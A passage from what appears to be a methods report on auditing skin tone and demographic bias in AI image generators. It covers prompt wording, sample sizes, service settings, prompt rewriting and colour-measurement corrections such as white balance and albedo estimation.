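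For simplicity, the luminance calculation assumes that the light dims evenly across the face and keeps its colour, that the skin has no shine, and that the camera doesn't compensate. Real cameras adjust their exposure, and people brighten dark photographs before posting them, so halving the light in a room rarely halves the luminance in the file. A diffusion model generates images that resemble these already exposed and edited photographs, without calculating light. The calculation therefore gives the size of the error that a difference in brightness would cause, but not how often models produce such a difference.

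### Why the wording is loose

A prompt that specifies "daylight" still allows most of the conditions it would need to exclude to keep lighting constant. Noon sun casts hard shadows under the brow and nose, while an overcast sky lights the face evenly. Light in open shade is bluish, and light at sunset is orange. Colour scientists have a standard daylight, D65, with a fixed mix of wavelengths, but nothing in the prompt makes the model use it.

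A "neutral background" may be white, grey or beige. The choice can affect how dark the face looks, because a camera on automatic exposure tends to darken the whole picture when pointed at a white wall. A model trained on such photographs might reproduce the effect. "Neutral background" also fits awkwardly with "daylight", since the first suggests a studio and the second suggests the outdoors. A photographer could satisfy both with a plain wall beside a window, but a model may satisfy only one.

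The model may also ignore the clause more often for some groups than for others. Suppose that everyone it draws has skin that would measure 60 in daylight, and that it follows "daylight" in 90% of the baseline images but only 60% of the images of homeless people, using half as much light in the rest. The average is then 58.4 for the baseline and 53.7 for homeless people. The auditor would find a gap of almost 5 points between two sets of people with identical skin, even though every prompt contained the same clause.

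Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion may systematically show certain stigmatised identities in different light or against different backgrounds. They say they control for this through the wording of the prompt, but a prompt can request the same light without guaranteeing it.

The control clause might affect some identities differently from others. Police mugshots are also front-facing photos against a plain wall. The list of identities includes having a criminal record and being on parole, so for these the clause could make the image look more like a police photo, with harsh flash.

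A plain background also removes clues about whether a face looks dark because of the skin or the light. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (2022) addresses this ambiguity by estimating the light from the surrounding scene and using it to help separate light from albedo. A plain wall could still be a useful colour reference if it were known to be grey, but asking for a "neutral" background doesn't guarantee that.

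### How other templates word their controls

Several recent studies use the format of an identity photo instead of describing a scene. Mucher and colleagues did so to make their race and skin tone measurements more reliable. Maurya and colleagues wrote a looser and a stricter version of their prompt for 210 occupations. The stricter version limits what else can vary in the picture without telling the model to avoid bias.

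*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) instead examines which faces language models judge to be trustworthy, criminal or intelligent, so its portraits had to differ mainly in the face.

| Study | Pose and framing | Background | Light | Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | "front-facing" | "neutral background" | "daylight" | Not specified |
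| Mucher and colleagues | "looking directly at the camera, symmetrical framing" | "clean background" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Maurya and colleagues, looser | "facing directly toward the camera" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Maurya and colleagues, stricter | "facing directly toward the camera" | "plain background" | Not specified | "without makeup" |
| Cherep and colleagues | "from the shoulders up", "eye level camera angle" | "plain white background" | "even lighting" | Not specified |
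| Balestri | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Only two of the studies mention light. One uses "even lighting", which rules out a shadow across half the face but doesn't specify the colour of the light, while the other uses "daylight", which roughly limits the colour but allows the hard shadows of noon. The two could be combined as "even daylight", though that would still leave the brightness open. For pictures of objects, Cherep and colleagues wrote a more specific description, with a "light gray seamless backdrop" and "soft studio lighting", which would suit portraits too.

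Mucher et al. and Maurya et al. rely on the identity photo format to produce suitable lighting. This is reasonable, since official photos usually have flat light and few shadows. But the format only implies this lighting, so the model may reproduce the pose and plain wall without it. Mucher et al. acknowledge that lighting and shadows on the face can still distort their skin tone measurements.

Only Maurya and colleagues exclude makeup. Excluding it matters most when the groups differ in how often the model draws women, because models often draw women in makeup. Their stricter wording only modestly reduced the skin tone gap between high-income and low-income prompts.

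Balestri added one word to the prompt, "photorealistic", which only steers the model away from illustrations and stylised characters. A longer clause might have changed the defaults he wanted to measure. He corrected for lighting after generating the images rather than in the prompt.

These differences make it hard to compare results across studies. If one study finds an average L* of 50 for a group and another finds 56, the gap could come from "daylight" in one and a white backdrop in the other.

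### Editing the person and keeping the scene

A researcher can take one finished picture and change only the person in it, instead of describing the scene in every prompt. Most studies that do this test software that analyzes pictures, such as a program that predicts someone's occupation. If the program's output changes when only the person's apparent race has changed, the scene can't be the reason.

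Lui and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 5,000 to 10,000 pictures for each of five occupations. They used software to mark the person's outline in each picture they kept. The model then repainted only the marked area, a technique called inpainting. It did this four times per picture, with prompts for a Black, Caucasian, Asian and Indian person in the same job, so all four versions share one background.

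Inpainting controls the setting much more firmly than the words "neutral background" do, but it doesn't control the light on the face, because the face is inside the repainted area. The model could still paint one group's faces in deeper shadow. Comparing each face with the brightness of the unchanged surroundings helps the auditor spot a mismatch.

The main drawback is that many images have to be thrown away. Lui and colleagues removed base images that showed the wrong occupation or distorted limbs. They then kept a set of four only if a race classifier assigned every face to the intended group, which left 1,200 sets per occupation. Even after this filtering, crowdworkers who checked 4,000 of the images saw no obvious flaws in only 85.1% of cases, and in 77.4% for mechanics. They chose the intended racial group in 91.0% of cases.

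The classifier step would be a serious problem in a skin tone audit. A classifier is more likely to accept faces that look typical of a group, so it may reject images of light-skinned Black people and dark-skinned East Asian people. The remaining images would then vary less in skin tone than the model's full output. No classifier could check for identities that don't show in a picture.

The base images also carry over the model's defaults. The pilots, for example, tended to look white before editing. Lui and colleagues argue that this matters little because the mask covers the original person, and the crowdworkers found no significant difference in image quality between the groups.

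Other studies describe the edit in words and have an editing model make it. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) starts from real photographs, so the original lighting is real. It uses the same instruction for each photograph, changing only the name of the target group. The instruction limits the edit to subtle changes in the face and requires the background, camera angle, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age to stay the same.

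*GeoBiaset* (2026) tests software that guesses where a photo was taken. It puts 28 different people into each scene, covering seven races and four combinations of gender and clothing. The editing prompt includes "Keep the lighting and the background as in image 1", but according to the captions, the background may still vary between edits. A model may not follow an editing instruction, just as it may not follow a control clause. The prompt also includes "Make the person pretty", which would be a poor choice for a skin tone study because image models tend to draw attractive people as white.

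Editing models can also change the person in ways the instruction didn't mention. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) treats an unrequested shift in race or gender as a distinct failure, and scores changes in skin tone separately on a scale where values above 3 mean lightening. General scores for image quality or prompt following don't reliably catch these failures, because an edit can look good and follow the prompt while also lightening the person's skin.

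Thong and colleagues edited faces without words by converting a photograph into a list of numbers, shifting those numbers in a chosen direction, and turning the result back into a picture. They found one direction that changed lightness (L*) while preserving the hue angle, and another that did the reverse. A ready-made "pale" direction changed both, so it couldn't separate the effect of lightness from that of hue.

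Even so, the scene didn't stay fixed. Converting a photograph to numbers and back could alter the background or the direction of the person's gaze before any edit to the skin. Thong and colleagues therefore compared each edited face with the reconstruction, not the original photograph. This removes the errors that both versions share, but not any that the edit adds. For instance, the whole picture's average contrast was 0.644 in the reconstructions, 0.630 after darkening the skin and 0.652 after lightening it.

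Cherep and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied the face with sliders, small additions to the image model that each strengthen one visible feature. Training a set of sliders took about nine hours on a high-end graphics processor. The ten sliders they chose for faces couldn't produce every kind of person. They tested ten descriptions, and all the sampled images matched for eight, but only 20% matched "hispanic person" and none matched "elderly person".

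The sliders didn't fully separate skin tone from race either. The automatic labelling system also suggested "South Asian Ethnicity" and "Black Ethnicity" for the slider named "Dark/Brown Skin". Moving that slider could change facial features along with skin colour, even if the auditor kept the background and lighting words constant.

All of these editing methods have a further drawback for auditing the image generator itself. The auditor wants to know what the model draws from a description alone, but an edited picture shows what it draws inside an existing scene. For example, the auditor could put "who is homeless" into an inpainting prompt and compare the repainted skin with that of a baseline person in the same spot. The result would describe the model's behaviour in that scene, and the auditor would have to repeat the test over many scenes to learn much about the model in general.

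## Generating enough images under known conditions

Even with the scene fixed, the random starting noise can create a false difference between groups in a small batch of images, or hide a real one. Generating more images reduces this error, but it doesn't correct for a service that rewrites prompts or refuses prompts about some groups more often than others.

### How many images a comparison needs

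The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. For the share p of images that show some feature, such as a woman, in a batch of n images:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the difference in mean L* (lightness) between two prompts, with n images each and a standard deviation of s within each prompt:

SE = s·√(2 / n)

A 95% margin extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The table assumes a true share of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 for L*:

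| Images per prompt | Standard error of the share | 95% margin for the share | 95% margin for the L* difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.17 | ±33 points | ±8.0 |
| 50 | 0.07 | ±14 points | ±3.2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | ±10 points | ±2.2 |
| 400 | 0.025 | ±5 points | ±1.1 |

Quadrupling the number of images only halves the margin of error. To be detected reliably, a gap must be larger than that margin. With 50 images per prompt, an auditor would miss a true gap of 3.2 about half the time, because the measured gap would fall within the margin. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 requires about 112 images per prompt.

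The standard deviation has to come from a trial batch, because it can vary a lot between prompts. In Balestri's images from Gemini, the standard deviation on the Monk scale was 0.61 for "a person" and 1.68 for "an individual". The second prompt would need almost eight times as many images for an equally precise average.

More images are needed to measure how often a model depicts a group that rarely appears. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users look for bias in 50 images per concept, a number chosen because an earlier study had used it and the software could process that many quickly. In one of the paper's examples, a user searched the images for Black people and found none. Finding none in 50 images is compatible with a true share of almost 6%, while finding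 none in 1,600, as Balestri did with Gemini, puts the share below about 0.2%.

An audit that compares many groups with one baseline should use extra images for the baseline, because an error in it shifts every comparison. With 93 identities and 50 images for each prompt, the margin is 3.2. Raising only the baseline to 500 images cuts the margin to 2.3 and increases the total number of images by less than a tenth. Even then, about five of the 93 identities would fall outside their margins by chance if none truly differed from the baseline.

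### Images, wordings and slot entries

Images generated from the same prompt vary because of random noise. Average results also vary with how the request is worded and which term fills the template's slot. Generating more images from one prompt reduces only the error from the noise.

Suppose an auditor wants the average L* for a request that people might phrase in many ways. With w wordings and n images for each:

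SE = √(σ_w² / w + σ_i² / (w·n))

Here σ_w is the standard deviation between the averages for different wordings, and σ_i is the standard deviation between images from one wording. If these are 3 and 8, the auditor can spend 400 images in several ways:

| Wordings | Images per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.0 |

With only one wording, the standard error would stay at 3.0 even with a million images. An auditor who ignored the effect of wording and treated the 400 images as independent evidence about the request would report a standard error of 0.4.

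Balestri found a large effect of this kind in GPT Image 1.5, where the share of men differed by about 11 standard errors between "a person" and "someone". Generating more images of "a person" alone could not have revealed this difference.

The formula is meant for a random sample of the wordings people might type, but the few that a researcher chooses are not a random sample. When comparing a group with the baseline, the auditor should use the same wordings for both. Any shift that a wording causes in both groups then cancels out, and only the difference between its effects on the two groups remains.

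The same arithmetic applies to slot entries. Suppose a study tests whether surnames common among Black Americans produce darker faces than surnames common among white Americans. If the averages for different surnames have a standard deviation of 4, generating one image for each of 400 surnames gives a standard error of 0.45 for a group's average. Dividing the same 400 images among eight surnames gives a standard error of 1.5. One image per entry is therefore enough, and even ideal, when the study measures only the average over many entries.

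It is not enough to support conclusions about a particular surname, or about how much the people shown for that surname vary. Cho and colleagues generated nine images per prompt, which is too few to describe one profession, but their 83 "person" prompts together give 747 images for describing professions in general. An audit of stigmatised identities likewise needs many images per identity if it reports a result for each one.

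### Settings to fix and record

Two batches of images are comparable only if the same model produced them with the same settings. An auditor can keep a copy of the model file for a model such as Stable Diffusion, but has to record the exact version and date when using a commercial service, because the company can replace the model. The model list in OpenAI's *Images* includes dated versions, such as "gpt-image-2-2026-04-21", alongside names like "chatgpt-image-latest", which could refer to a different model next month.

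An audit may be impossible to repeat even if it names the exact model version. OpenAI retired DALL-E 2, which Naik and Nushi tested, in May 2026 and shut down GPT Image 1 in October. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gives August 17, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for all Imagen models, including the one Mucher and colleagues audited. Auditors should therefore publish their images, as Balestri did, so that others can at least measure them again.

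Resolution and picture shape matter because a tall picture leaves room for more of the body, which can make the face smaller. Guidance strength controls how closely the model follows the prompt, and raising it usually makes the images less varied. The auditor should also record the number of denoising steps and the sampling method, since either can change the picture a given noise sample produces.

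Balestri fixed only the resolution, at 1024 × 1024 pixels, and left everything else at the default to match what ordinary users do. That is sensible for describing what users get, but a default can vary between prompts. OpenAI's "auto" option picks the size, quality and background based on the prompt. Two prompts that differ only in the group could then get different settings, and the template would no longer isolate the effect of the group. Some newer models also plan the picture before drawing it, so the amount of planning is another setting to fix. OpenAI warns that more planning can introduce unwanted changes.

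A seed is a number that determines the starting noise. If the auditor generates a baseline image and a group image from each seed, the two often share a layout, and the difference within each pair contains less random variation. With n pairs and a correlation of ρ between the L* values in a pair:

SE = s·√(2(1 − ρ) / n)

With 50 pairs, a standard deviation of 8 and a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the margin of error from 3.2 to 2.3, about what 100 unpaired images per prompt would give. If the group word changes the whole composition, the correlation may be near zero, and pairing then doesn't reduce the margin. The auditor can calculate the correlation from the images, and gets the smaller margin only by analysing them as pairs.

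Even with shared seeds, the group word can change the lighting. A large sample is still necessary, since results from five seeds may depend on those five. Some services don't offer seeds. For example, OpenAI doesn't list one among the options for its image generation tool.

### When the service rewrites the prompt

Many commercial services have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's chat models do this automatically when a user asks for an image. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a tabby cat hugging an otter, and the revision adds a "warm, heartwarming style". In a portrait, the word "warm" could make the skin yellower.

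In an example from Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, which covers the Imagen models, the rewriter turns one request for a painting of a raccoon into two different prompts, one for each image. Both add dramatic shadows that the user didn't ask for. If this happened in an audit, 50 images from one template could come from 50 different prompts.

A rewriter can also drop the control clause. To take an invented example, "a person who is homeless, neutral background, daylight" might become "a weathered older man on city steps at dusk". The new prompt specifies a sex and an age and replaces the controlled scene with a dim one.

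Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes a prompt rewriter for DALL-E 3, now retired, whose goals included more diverse images. Such a rewriter might add "Black" or "Asian" to some requests for "a person" but leave requests for "a white person" unchanged. This would change the baseline images but not the images for "a white person", so part of the difference between them would come from the rewriter.

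*Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) likewise proposes rewriting prompts to reduce bias. But a language model can also make bias worse. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* found that image systems built on language models followed prompts better than other systems but had a larger demographic skew. An auditor therefore can't assume that rewriting shifts results in a known direction.

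Services differ in how much of this an auditor can see:

| Service | When it rewrites | Can the auditor read the new prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through a chat model | Automatically | Yes |
| OpenAI, direct requests to GPT Image models | Unclear | No |
| Google, Imagen | By default, but users can turn it off | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words |
| Microsoft, DALL-E 3 (retired) | Always | Yes |

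The psoriasis prompt from Wilson and colleagues has only 14 words, but a long, careful control clause can push a template prompt past Imagen's 30-word limit and hide the rewriting from the auditor.

If the service returns the rewritten prompt, the auditor should save it with the original and record the names of the language model and the image model. The auditor can then search the saved prompts to count how often "neutral background" and "daylight" remained for each group, and how often the rewriting added a race, sex or age. The images still need to be checked. For occupation prompts, *Aligned but Stereotypical?* found that the demographic attributes in text decoded from the language model matched those in the images only 64% of the time.

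Venice, a service with optional prompt rewriting, suggests getting repeatable results by saving one rewritten prompt and reusing it with rewriting off and a fixed seed. This is useful for testing another setting, but it would be a poor way to audit the service. If the rewriter makes a nurse female in nine requests out of ten, an auditor who saves a single rewrite will find either all women or all men. An auditor who wants to describe what users get needs a new rewrite for each image, while one studying the image model alone should turn rewriting off for every group.

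### Refusals and unusable images

Some requests produce no image, and some images have no measurable face. If these losses are equally common for every group and unrelated to skin tone, they only reduce the sample size. Otherwise they can bias the comparison.

Suppose a service refuses 20 of 100 requests, and 48 of the 80 images it returns (60%) show women. If it had filled every request, the share showing women could have been from 48% to 68%, depending on whom the other 20 images showed. Sending more requests won't narrow that range if the service keeps refusing a fifth of them.

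When the refusal happens also matters. OpenAI's error messages can specify whether a block came from the input, such as the prompt, or from the generated image. A block on the prompt usually leaves the audit with little or no data for that group. A block on the image is harder to handle because the filter removes pictures based on what they show. Balestri, citing his own earlier work, reports that OpenAI and Google models moderated female-specific content more strictly than male-specific content. Such a filter could remove more women from one group than from another, and so change the first group's average skin tone.

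OpenAI advises developers to change a blocked prompt before trying again. In an audit, this would give the groups whose prompts were blocked a different wording from everyone else, so it is better to record the refusal and leave the prompt unchanged. The auditor can safely retry after server failures and rate limits, because these have nothing to do with the prompt's content.

Face detection can cause a similar bias. Suppose that 80 of a group's 100 images have an L* of 60 and the other 20 have an L* of 40, giving an average of 56. If the detector misses half of the darker faces, the average of the remaining images rises to 57.8, making the group look lighter than it is. Balestri avoided this problem because his software found a face in all 3,200 images, but detection could fail on many images if the prompts lead the model to draw people from behind or far away.

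Auditors need to choose in advance a rule for images with several people. Balestri measured only the largest face, assuming that it belonged to the main subject. That assumption is reasonable for the prompt "a person", but with "a person who has a disability", the largest face might belong to a carer closer to the camera. Excluding every image with more than one person avoids measuring the wrong face, but it removes more images from groups that the model tends to draw with other people. The auditor can run the analysis under both rules to see whether the result changes.

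For each group, the auditor should report the number of requests, refusals, images without a detected face and images with several people. Generating replacements until every group has 50 usable images keeps the sample sizes equal, but it doesn't remove the selection bias, because the replacements pass through the same filters.

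## Measuring skin colour and correcting for light

Balestri's audit reduces each image of about a million pixels to two numbers, a lightness (L*) and a hue angle (h*). The auditor has to decide which pixels count as skin and how to average them, and these decisions alone can change whether a face is classified as light or dark. The auditor can then try to correct for the lighting, but each method can add its own errors.

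### From pixels to lightness and hue

Thong and colleagues published a procedure that needs no human rater:

1. Mark the skin, either by hand or with a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as skin, hair, lips and so on.
2. Convert the skin pixels to CIELAB and calculate L* and h* for each one.
3. Sort the pixels into five groups of similar colour with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
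4. Find the most common L* and h* in each group.
5. Drop the two darkest groups and average the other three, giving larger groups more weight.

Thong and colleagues use five colour groups, a number taken from painters, who often simplify a picture to five levels of light and dark. They drop the darkest groups to remove beards and shaded skin. Grouping by colour works from any angle, whereas the earlier method they built on used facial landmarks to find the skin, which is difficult when a face is turned to the side.

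An invented face with 10,000 skin pixels shows how much the last step matters:

| Group | Pixels | L* |
|---|---|---|
| Shine on the forehead | 1,000 | 78 |
| Lit cheek | 3,500 | 66 |
| Rest of the lit skin | 3,000 | 60 |
| Shaded side | 1,800 | 45 |
| Stubble and deep shadow | 700 | 28 |

The average of all the pixels is 59.0, which counts as dark, but leaving out the two darkest groups raises it to 65.2, which counts as light. Balestri uses four groups instead of five and adds them from largest to smallest until they contain at least 36% of the skin. Applying that rule to the groups in the table keeps the second and third rows and gives an average of 63.2. All three rules are defensible, but averages from studies that use different rules aren't comparable.

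Keeping the lightest groups also keeps any shine. Shine is light that bounces off the skin's surface without reaching the pigment, so it adds roughly the same amount of light to any face. If it adds 4% of the incoming light, skin with an L* of 60 rises to 63.4, while skin at 35 rises to 42.0. A model that generates glossy faces would therefore seem to have a smaller skin tone gap. Balestri's rule is safer because shine usually covers only a small part of the face.

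Studies also differ in which part of the face they measure. Balestri's software places 468 landmarks on the face, outlines the cheeks, jaw and nose, and excludes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It then extends the outline upwards, because the landmarks stop short of the hairline. In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler option that uses two squares on the cheeks, each 15% as wide as the face. Cheeks have fairly even skin, but people may wear blush there.

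Careful pixel selection can exclude a shadow on one side of the nose, but it can't correct for dim light across the whole image. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) tested this on computer-generated close-ups of skin, where the amount of melanin is known exactly. It compared three ways of measuring the individual typology angle (ITA) under 18 kinds of lighting. With the method that marks out the skin, melanin alone explained 50% of the variation in ITA, and melanin and lighting together explained 72%. The figures were 47% and 68% for colour grouping, and 39% and 70% for a method based on calibrated patches, which was the most sensitive to light. These results come from close-ups, but portraits offer no obvious advantage, since their lighting is also unknown.

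### What hue adds

Lightness separates Black and white faces well. In the audit by Mucher and colleagues, for example, the classifier labelled most faces with an L* below 40 as Black. This may be why fairness research relied on lightness for so long.

Measuring lightness alone works less well once groups other than Black and white people are included. Thong and colleagues plotted lightness (L*) against hue (h*) for the Chicago Face Database, in which people reported their own ethnicity. Latino and white faces had about the same lightness, and both groups varied widely in hue. Asian faces were mostly on the yellow side. Black and Indian faces were darker than the rest, but the Black faces were yellower than the Indian ones. An auditor who measured only L* could cover the whole range from light to dark with images of Black and white people and not notice that the yellower light tones were missing.

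Hue can also show changes in a generator's output that lightness misses. Thong and colleagues measured a collection of 70,000 face photographs from the web, then 10,000 faces from each of two generators trained on it:

| | Light | Reddish | Both dark and yellowish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 66.3% | 81.9% | 4.7% |
| StyleGAN3 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| P2, a diffusion model | 65.3% | 83.4% | 4.6% |

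P2 generated slightly fewer light faces than its training data contained, so an audit of lightness alone would have shown a small improvement. But it also generated more reddish faces, even though the training data was already mostly reddish. Both changes are small, and the generators didn't use text prompts, so the result supports measuring hue more than it supports any general claim about image models.

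### Matching a colour to the Monk scale

Many audits convert the measured colour to a step on the Monk scale by finding the nearest of its ten reference shades. The shades are unevenly spaced, which distorts the result. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that shades 5 and 6 take up most of the range when software measures distance in red, green and blue values, so many different faces end up in the middle of the scale. Jin, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of matching on 2,337 generated faces that people had rated. Only roughly 36% of its labels were right (a precision of 0.36), even when a label one step off counted as correct.

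Their own classifier, a neural network trained on rated images, reached 0.90. However, part of it first learned to sort faces into six groups by geographic origin, such as European, African and South Asian, and it uses the facial features learned in that task to classify skin tone. This may well help it predict human ratings, but it is a serious problem for an audit of whether a model links race and skin tone, because the classifier can use signs of ethnicity to estimate skin tone. The human ratings may have the same problem, since Cook and colleagues found that people rate white faces as lighter than Black faces with the same measured lightness.

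In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people, with one Monk rating per person. They note that strong light can make someone at step 10 look like step 3. Because every photograph of a person has the same rating, the network has to learn to discount the light. Its estimates were within one step of the person's rating about 90% of the time, while earlier methods often did little better than chance. But the classifier also receives the whole face, so it could rely on features other than skin.

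The safest choice for an audit is to report L* and h* directly and add Monk steps only to help readers picture the result.

### Correcting colour from the background

Balestri corrected his images for light before measuring them. The first step, contrast equalisation, divides a picture into tiles and spreads out the lightness values within each one, up to a limit. This brings out detail in dark and washed-out areas, but it can exaggerate skin texture, so he blended the result equally with the original.

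The second step is white balance, which removes a colour cast. If a white wall looks orange in a picture, the light was probably orange. Reducing red and raising blue until the wall looks white should also correct the face. Many cameras and programs assume that the average colour of a picture is grey, but that assumption fails for portraits because skin fills so much of the frame. Balestri's software excludes the face, takes the brightest remaining pixels as white, and applies the same correction to the whole picture.

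This should work well when the brightest thing behind the person is white or grey, but a coloured background causes an error. Suppose a face has an L* of 60, an a* of 15 and a b* of 20, giving a hue angle of 53.1°. The light is neutral, but the wall is cream and reflects a tenth less blue than a white one. The software treats the wall as white under yellowish light and raises blue by 11% across the image. The face's b* falls to about 16.0 and its hue angle to 46.9°, so the correction makes accurately coloured skin look redder.

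Clothing can cause the same error, because only the face is excluded. A road worker's yellow jacket is a bad reference, unlike a doctor's white coat, so in an audit of occupations the correction could create a difference in hue between two groups with identical skin. A bright window behind the person is also unreliable, since the daylight may differ in colour from the lamp that lights the face.

White balance may also change brightness. Balestri doesn't specify whether the software only evens out the three colour channels or also scales the brightest background pixels up to full white. With that scaling, a face in front of a grey backdrop that reflects half the light would become twice as bright, raising its L* from 60 to 80, for example.

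Contrast equalisation is riskier for lightness, because a pixel's new value depends on what else is in its tile. Skin tends to get darker next to a white wall, where it is among the darkest things in the tile, and lighter next to a black curtain. Suppose equalisation would move an L* of 60 to 52 beside the wall and to 68 beside the curtain. After blending with the original, the two faces would measure 56 and 64, a gap of 8 points between people with the same skin colour. Balestri's software changes only the L* channel in this step, which protects hue. Thong and colleagues found that scaling the contrast of all the pixel values can also change the hue angle.

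Balestri argues that the correction matters because warm, cinematic light darkens the raw measurements and hides how light-skinned the generated people are. This is plausible, but he doesn't report the uncorrected figures, and he judges that the correction worked because most images looked more consistent afterwards. An auditor who uses this method should publish skin tone both before and after correction, because a change in the ranking of the groups would show that the finding depends on the correction.

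A control clause specifying a neutral background makes white balance more reliable. Balestri's prompts had no such clause, so his software had to work with whatever background the model generated.

### Estimating the skin's own colour

Albedo estimation tries to remove the effect of both the colour and the brightness of the light. A neural network separates an image of a face into two layers, one for the light and one for the share of light that the skin reflects, and the auditor measures only the second.

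Cho and colleagues used this method in DALL-EVAL. Their software located the face and estimated its albedo with TRUST, a system that uses the rest of the scene to work out the light. They then calculated ITA from the albedo and found the nearest Monk shade. To test the method, Cho, Zala and Bansal, in *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, had two trained people rate 78 images from Stable Diffusion and compared their ratings with four automatic methods:

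| How the method finds skin | What it measures | Average gap from people, in Monk steps | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rules | Raw colour | 3.03 | 9% | 57% |
| Segmentation network | Raw colour | 2.97 | 11% | 62% |
| Face landmarks | Raw colour | 2.93 | 9% | 66% |
| Face landmarks | ITA of the albedo | 2.25 | 25% | 95% |

Better skin selection barely helped, but switching to albedo reduced the gap by 0.68 steps. This supports correcting for light, though the last method also replaced average colour with ITA, which may explain some of the improvement. Cho and colleagues tested only one albedo estimator, so the comparison doesn't show whether another would do better.

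A gap of 2.25 steps is still large on a ten-point scale. If faces were spread evenly across the scale, rating every face a 5 would give an average gap of 2.5. The percentages also imply that the estimate was exactly three steps off in 44% of cases. If it was usually three steps too dark, the error would largely cancel when comparing two groups, but if the method gives most faces a 5, it would hide real differences.

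The results for professions point towards the second explanation. For Stable Diffusion, the average was exactly 5.00 for 13 of the 83 professions and below 5 for none. The highest averages were for farmers (5.92), geologists (5.77), miners (5.59) and painters (5.56). Cho and colleagues concluded that models draw fairly similar skin tones for all professions, but their method might have given a similar result even if the skin tones had differed.

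*Analyzing and Improving the Skin Tone Consistency and Bias* (Zeng and Kalantari, 2024) explains that albedo estimation is ambiguous because one picture can fit either dark skin in bright light or light skin in dim light. Pixels with an L* of 35, for instance, could show skin that measures 35 in full light, or skin that would measure 48 in full light but is getting half as much. The paper cites two earlier studies showing that estimators tend to resolve this ambiguity towards lighter skin in dimmer light. One of these, *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, introduced TRUST and reports that nobody had previously measured bias in facial albedo estimation.

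In their own test, Zeng and Kalantari sorted face photographs into fair, medium, tan and dark skin, took 100 of each, and estimated the light in every one. The estimates for dark-skinned people were generally dimmer. They also differed in the direction of the light, which adjusting the brightness wouldn't fix. A second light estimator also produced a separate cluster for dark skin.

Software sorted the photographs in this test by how dark the skin looked, so the "dark" group may have included some lighter-skinned people in dim rooms, for whom a dim estimate of the light is correct. That could explain part of the difference in brightness, so the earlier studies are stronger evidence that estimators make skin too light.

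If the error is larger for darker faces, albedo estimation will shrink the measured gap between lighter and darker groups. TRUST was designed to reduce this bias, but a plain background removes many of the clues it relies on. A control clause that helps white balance may therefore make albedo estimation worse.

Schneider and colleagues tested TRUST together with the grouping method from Thong and colleagues. They measured the skin in 827 photographs with two methods, each with and without TRUST, and used the results to colour a virtual human. Across 19,848 rendered pictures, colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. The rendering software could have caused some of those errors, so they can't be attributed to skin measurement alone. The difference is still a good reason to check a method's accuracy separately for light and dark faces, since an average over all faces would hide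 it.

### Balestri's skin tone results

After correction, Balestri matched each face to the colours of three scales. The results for the Fitzpatrick types show how light the default person is:

| Wording | GPT Image 1.5, types I–II | GPT Image 1.5, types IV–VI | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, types I–II | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, types IV–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 89.3% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 7.8% |
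| "a person" | 94.3% | 0.2% | 28.4% | 17.9% |
| "an individual" | 90.1% | 0.8% | 51.3% | 24.5% |
| "someone" | 93.0% | 0.0% | 69.2% | 11.0% |

GPT hardly ever drew medium or dark skin. Gemini did in about 15% of its images, even though the race classifier labelled 96% of them white and none Black. Some of these may show white people with tans or heavy make-up, and the classifier may have mislabelled others. Race counts alone would have hidden this clear difference between the two models.

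It is less clear which model draws a wider range of skin tones, because the answer depends on the scale. On PERLA, an 11-step scale on which higher numbers mean lighter skin, Gemini's skin tones varied more than GPT's for all four wordings. On the Monk scale, GPT's varied more for three of the four. The scales differ most for "a person", where the standard deviation on the Monk scale was 0.61 for Gemini and 1.48 for GPT, but on PERLA it was 0.95 for Gemini and 0.78 for GPT. The images are the same, so the disagreement must come from the scales. Gemini's Monk average for that wording was 5.14, close to the middle shades where Jin and colleagues found that faces cluster. That clustering may have made Gemini's skin tones look more alike than they were. Averages and spreads for L* and h* would have settled the question, but Balestri reports only the three scales.

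### Makeup on the measured skin

Women measured darker than men on all three scales. Many of them wear blush and contouring, which shades the cheeks and the edges of the face, and Balestri suspects this is partly responsible. The mask leaves out the lips and eyes, where makeup is most obvious, but includes the cheeks.

Neither white balance nor albedo estimation can correct for makeup. White balance changes the whole picture at once, so a cheek with blush stays pinker than the forehead. Albedo estimation separates light from surface colour, and makeup is part of the surface, so even a perfect estimator would measure the colour of the blush instead of the skin under it.

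Makeup that is mainly red affects hue more than lightness. Suppose the bare skin averages an L* of 60, an a* of 15 and a b* of 20, and blush covers a fifth of the measured area, where it raises a* by 15 and lowers L* by 5. The average L* then falls by 1 point, while the average a* rises to 18, which moves the hue angle from 53.1° to 48.0°. Contouring and dark foundation would have a larger effect on L*.

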